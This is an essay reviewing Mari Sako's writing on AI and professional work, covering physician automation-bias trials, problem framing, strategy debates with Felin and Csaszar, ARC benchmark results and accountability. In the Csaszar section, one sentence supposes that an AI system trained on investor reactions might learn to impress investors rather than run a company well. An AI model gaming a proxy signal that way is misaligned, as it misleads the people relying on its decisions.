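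Sako calls the opposite error "falling asleep at the wheel", a phrase from a 2021 experiment with recruiters. People who have high-quality AI may make less effort. She also cites "Asleep at the Keyboard?", but that study tested the security of code written by GitHub's Copilot, not programmers' effort, so it gives her little support.

Trials with doctors have since found signs of both errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, not significantly different from the 74% scored by those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The doctors may have ignored good advice or not known how to ask for it.

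*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could see ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could see recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the cases. The physicians did not have to consult the AI, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

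Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They scored the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, so the scores reflected more than accuracy. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

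These averages seem to include the three cases where both groups had good advice, so the harm in the other three was probably about twice as large. The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad AI advice than with good AI advice, but no group worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This makes Sako's question about training more pressing, because inexperienced professionals may gain most from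 AI but are also most easily misled by it.

She asks whether less-than-perfect AI might keep professionals alert and motivated, rather like a speed limit on a road. This would demand a lot from them, because to do better than an unchecked AI system that is wrong in 1% of cases, staff using one that is wrong in 10% must catch more than nine in every ten errors. The Pakistani trial is also discouraging, since half of the flawed group's recommendations contained errors and these still misled the doctors. Frequent errors can't keep people alert if people don't notice them. A firm could instead keep its everyday system as accurate as possible and plant a few known errors to test its staff.

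### How far professionals can shape the outcome

Sako thinks that much of this is up to professionals themselves and that they should lead in settling it. Her examples are Hollywood scriptwriters, who won limits on the misuse of AI-generated material, and programmers who had gone to court over the use of their code in AI products. Neither example is strong evidence for her claim, because the writers won by going on strike, not through anything like a licence to practise, and the programmers' cases were still undecided when she wrote.

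The investment banks are a better example, because teams there chose how to use similar technology and their choices affected what juniors learned. But professionals' interests differ. Senior partners decide how a law firm uses AI and how many trainees it takes on, and they may profit from decisions that leave the next generation with fewer places.

Faulconbridge and colleagues argue that there is a more basic gap in theories of the professions, which usually locate expertise in the individual professional, who uses technology as a tool. Generative AI produces drafts and analyses that shape what the professional does next, so they think researchers should study how people and machines produce expertise together. On this view, researchers can't decide in advance which of Abbott's three parts belongs to the human. The argument is plausible, but so far it offers research questions rather than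 predictions that could compete with Sako's.

They also draw attention to clients, whom Sako's column mostly leaves out. Some law firms are trying out chatbots that summarise the law for prospective clients and work out which services they need, but the firm still decides when a lawyer steps in. People who take the same problem to a general-purpose chatbot decide for themselves whether to see a lawyer, and the profession has much less influence over that choice.

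## Judgment, problem framing and the limits of automation, 2025 to 2026

In 2024, Sako expected generative AI to affect every part of professional work. In her next two pieces, she described its limits. She and Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar at the University of Utah, argued in 2025 that AI cannot reason far beyond the data it learned from. In 2026, she argued that people have to frame a problem before AI can help solve it. AI's record as of late 2026 contradicts much of the first argument but less of the second.

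### Predicting from the past

An AI model learns patterns from past data and uses them to produce likely outputs. In their April 2025 column, *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, Felin and Sako accept that this approach works very well for recurring, well-defined problems with plenty of data. They think it fails when the relevant data are missing, wrong or in dispute, which they say is typical of the most important decisions.

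Felin and Sako illustrate the limit with puzzles. In one, people and language models are given an alphabet with "b" and "u" swapped, so it starts "a u c d". They must work out what "q r s t" becomes if "a u c d" becomes "a u c e". The last letter moves forward by one, and "b" follows "t" in this alphabet, so the answer is "q r s b". People find this easy. The language models in the study often got it wrong, although they could solve the same puzzle with the ordinary alphabet. Felin and Sako infer that the models were relying on memorised patterns.

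Felin and Sako also cite the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet keeps the test puzzles off the internet so that no model can train on them. Children can solve many of the puzzles, and Felin and Sako reported that people still did much better than any AI system, including OpenAI's o3 model of December 2024.

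Felin and Sako argue that people can reason "counter-to-data". They can reject evidence that others find conclusive, or form a hypothesis and run an experiment that creates new evidence. Felin and Sako write that such reasoning and experimenting "cannot be automated". Their example is Airbnb. Investors and hotel experts saw no sign that travellers would want to stay in strangers' homes. The founders thought the real obstacle was trust, and that something like a ratings system could overcome it. They built a platform to find out, and so produced the missing data.

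Airbnb shows that the available data can mislead, but not how often founders are right to ignore them. Many founders have presumably ignored discouraging evidence and failed, but people don't cite them as examples. Felin and Sako cite broader evidence from Bonelli, who found that venture capitalists with predictive software favoured start-ups resembling past successes and were less likely to back one that became a major success.

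Felin and Sako also cite a study by Gius, which supports their argument less well. Gius found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success, and Felin and Sako think AI cannot capture disagreement well. But the judges' scores are data, and a very simple program could calculate how far apart they are. The finding is a good reason not to average experts' opinions, but it is weak evidence that algorithms can't use them.

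### Framing comes before diagnosis

Sako's essay "Should AI Do Strategy? A Professional Perspective" appeared in March 2026 in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), a set of short essays from a debate held the previous August. Sako treats strategists, who decide an organisation's long-term direction, as professionals, so she applies Abbott's categories of diagnosis, inference and treatment to their work. She thinks machine learning may largely automate diagnosis, and rule-based expert systems may automate inference. She considers treatment, which for her includes reaching the decision, the hardest to automate.

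The first of her two reasons is that neither rules nor machine learning has fully captured experts' tacit know-how. This is surprising, because in 2020 she used the idea of the "AI fallacy" to argue that a machine need not copy how experts think. If that was right, uncaptured know-how is a problem only where a machine has no other way to reach a good decision.

Her second and stronger reason is that real problems call for professional judgment, which she describes as an informed decision in a specific context. An exam tests whether somebody can correctly answer a question the examiner has already written. Sako notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97% on the American medical licensing exam, but clients do not arrive with a well-written question. For example, a company may ask a consultant how to cut its wage bill when the actual problem is that its prices are too low.

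Someone has to decide what the problem is, and Sako places this step before diagnosis. In 2020 she had treated the two as roughly the same, with defining the client's problem as the first of a lawyer's three tasks. Separating them lets her concede that AI can diagnose while keeping problem framing for people. She accepts that AI can suggest problems worth solving, but thinks people have to choose among them. She also thinks that different firms will rightly choose differently, and that a firm gains its advantage from this choice and not from having AI, which its competitors have too.

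Sako also borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. A task is easy to learn if what one does has a simple link to an outcome that one can observe reliably. It is hard if the right action depends heavily on context, or if the problem needs a new kind of solution. Answering an exam question is easy, while assessing a real client's problem is hard. Many strategy tasks are hard because so many things affect how a firm performs.

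### One legal workflow

By 2026 Sako considers her earlier distinction between substitution and augmentation too crude, partly because people now use AI in several ways within a single task. She also complains that official lists of an occupation's tasks leave out the order in which people do them. She wants researchers to study whole workflows, in which automated and augmented steps follow one another.

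An invented legal case shows what the change involves, since Sako does not work through one herself. In it, a manufacturer asks its lawyer whether it can end a contract with a supplier that keeps delivering late.

| Step | Who does it | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what the client needs | Lawyer, with AI suggesting questions | Often only in hindsight |
| Find the contract, emails and delivery records | AI | Search a sample by hand |
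| List the late deliveries and the relevant clauses | AI | Compare with the documents |
| Decide whether the delays justify ending the contract | AI drafts, lawyer revises | Only if a court rules on it |
| Choose whether to end it, renegotiate or claim damages | Lawyer and client | Partly, from what happens next |
| Write to the supplier | AI drafts, lawyer approves | Read the letter |

Suppose the client's main need is to keep its factory running through the winter. A lawyer who finds this out will probably try to renegotiate. Otherwise, the lawyer may pass the client's question to the AI as it stands, and the AI could then do every later step correctly and still leave the factory without parts. This is Sako's point about framing. A list of tasks would not show it, because the harm from a mistake in the first step only appears in the last.

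The workflow also shows how augmentation could turn into substitution, a possibility Sako raised in a 2022 footnote. At first the lawyer might rewrite half of the AI's analysis in the fourth step. If after a year she is changing almost nothing, her firm has little reason to keep paying her to revise it, and that step will have gone from augmented to automated without anyone redesigning her job.

Sako nevertheless concludes that AI will complement rather than replace people in problem formulation and judgment. She does not explain why these steps should be exempt from the same drift, and she allows that technology may one day make hard-to-learn tasks easy. This could happen, for example, if professionals spelled out what they look for. Furlong's *Decoding and deploying legal judgment* suggests that lawyers might identify the components of their own judgment, which would help them train juniors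 and check AI's work. Doing so would presumably also help AI developers.

### Csaszar's reply

Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan argues in the same debate that AI can do strategy if people make strategy "verifiable", so that they can check how good a decision was. He imagines a system in which one AI agent proposes a plan, another criticizes it, and others simulate competitors and customers, rather than a chief executive asking a chatbot for the company's next move. Chess programs became superhuman by combining a fairly rough evaluation of each position with an enormous search, and he thinks a strategy system could do the same with business models.

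Csaszar responds to the charge that AI only looks backward by arguing that people, too, learn only from past experience. In his view, AI lacks a signal to learn from in strategy. Each game a chess program plays ends in a clear result, but a company may wait years for the results of a strategy and still not know what caused them. He therefore wants researchers to build tests, such as predicting how share prices will respond to strategic announcements, or having experts compare plans by people and by AI.

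In a study by Csaszar and others, experienced investors rated business plans from a language model more highly, on average, than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. The introduction to the journal's special issue, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), describes work by Kumar and colleagues in which machine learning predicted the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than human decision-makers did. Neither result shows that AI chose a strategy that worked. Investors can like a bad plan, and a share price on the day of an announcement reflects what investors expect, so a system trained on these signals might learn to impress investors instead of running a good company.

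In a less encouraging study by Kanis and colleagues, described in the same introduction, people with access to a language model considered a strategic problem more broadly but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve.

Felin is much more skeptical of AI than either Csaszar or Sako is. He argues that a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633 would have described Galileo as wrong, because it can only restate the dominant view. In his abstract for the talk *AI and Actor-Specific Decisions*, he proposes keeping AI away from decisions that are forward-looking, individual, reasoning-intensive and experimental. Sako's position is closer to Csaszar's than to Felin's, since she and Csaszar both trace AI's difficulty to the missing link between action and outcome, though they disagree about how much of that link researchers can supply.

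### New problems in late 2026

The ARC puzzles no longer support the argument in the 2025 column. Chollet's organisation has since released two harder versions, and ARC Prize lists scores for all three. The table gives the best result on each as of late November 2026.

| Test | What the solver faces | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | The original grid puzzles | 98.5% (several models) |
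| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games with no stated rules or goal | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The last score depends on the software around the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Human players remember their own reasoning, so the adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people.

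Progress was very fast on either measure. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had put those two models at 0.43% and 0.18%. Some of the rise may come from better test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official setup. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories. A low score can therefore reflect the test setup as well as the model's ability.

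ARC-AGI-3 matters most here because it requires the experimenting that Felin and Sako said nobody could automate. A player has to try things, work out the rules and discover what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes how such a system can work. Each agent tests a hypothesis about the rules with a short series of moves, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The model had no training on the test games, so it reasons from data it has created.

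Experimenting is still much easier in a game than in a business. Moves take little effort, the response is immediate, and a designer has made sure that there is a goal to find. Airbnb's founders, by contrast, had to persuade real people to let strangers into their homes. The claim that experimenting cannot be automated is wrong in general, but it could still be right about slow and expensive experiments that involve other people.

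The clearest evidence that AI can solve new problems comes from mathematics. According to Faisal, the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. Neither conjecture had been proved before, so the models could not have memorised a proof.

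People had posed both questions, which is consistent with Sako's emphasis on framing. Faisal reports a similar judgment from the ARC Prize team, who say AI can now work through open problems "once they are formalised". The team is building ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

The proofs also show that Sako's term "hard to learn" is ambiguous. A task can be hard because nobody knows in advance what will work, or because nobody can tell afterwards whether it did. An unsolved problem in mathematics is extremely hard in the first way but not in the second, because mathematicians can check a proof once they have it. Strategy is usually hard in both ways. AI now solves such mathematical problems, which suggests that the lack of a reliable check is the more serious obstacle, as Csaszar argues.

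### Choosing what to do

Framing also means choosing which problems deserve attention. The sociologist James Evans, another participant in the *Can AI Do Strategy?* debate, describes a 2026 study he wrote with Hao and others. Scientists who adopted AI tools received 160% more citations and reached senior positions 1.3 years earlier. But they moved towards established areas with plenty of data, and the range of questions they studied narrowed.

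This resembles Bonelli's finding about investors. It gives Sako a reason to want people to frame the problems, but it also complicates her division of labour, because these scientists were still choosing their own questions. A tool that works best with abundant data can influence which problems people choose, even if it never proposes one. Some of the narrowing may have another cause, since scientists who already preferred data-rich questions probably had more reason to adopt AI.

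People also have to choose which tasks to give to AI. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School describes an experiment with the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within the model's abilities and 20% worse on tasks beyond them. A consultant who misjudges what the model can do may therefore do worse than one without AI. Newer models can do far more than GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show which tasks are beyond AI today.

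Neither study tests whether AI could frame a problem well by itself. Lakhani proposes tournaments in which people, people with AI and eventually AI agents alone work on the same strategic challenges. To test Sako's claim, the organisers would have to give entrants a messy situation rather than a stated problem, because stating the problem would do the framing for them.

### Whether full automation is desirable

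Sako ends her essay by distinguishing what AI could do from what people should want it to do. Some people object to AI because they think it does a job badly, and this objection weakens as AI improves. Others object on principle, and would do so even if AI did the job perfectly. Sako takes this distinction from Friis and Riley's research on American attitudes to AI at work, and wants strategy scholars to debate objections on principle separately from AI's performance.

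The introduction to the special issue presents Sako as mainly concerned with what AI should do, but most of her essay is about what it can do. She concedes that few people would find it morally repugnant to let AI do all or most strategy work, unlike jobs where a human touch is central. She recommends looking at which tasks employees say they would like to automate. Employees know their work well, but they have an interest in keeping the parts that pay, and a client who can't afford a lawyer may want different tasks automated.

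Accountability supports Sako's case better than repugnance does. Aaron Chatterji, who took part in the debate while he was OpenAI's chief economist, distinguishes what AI can do from what people will let it do, and expects organisations to want a human to answer for a strategy's success or failure. The special issue's introduction lists accountability as one of four conditions for handing decisions to AI, along with frequent feedback, limits on the damage from a mistake and a clear objective. According to the introduction, AI will take over first "where its performance is most measurable", as it did in financial trading.

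These conditions can conflict with Sako's hope for a debate on principle. If a firm can measure that AI makes better decisions, competition may push it to delegate those decisions to AI before anyone has settled whether it should. Professions such as law and medicine are better placed to hold that debate because their regulators can require a licensed person to answer for the work, whereas anyone may call themselves a strategist.
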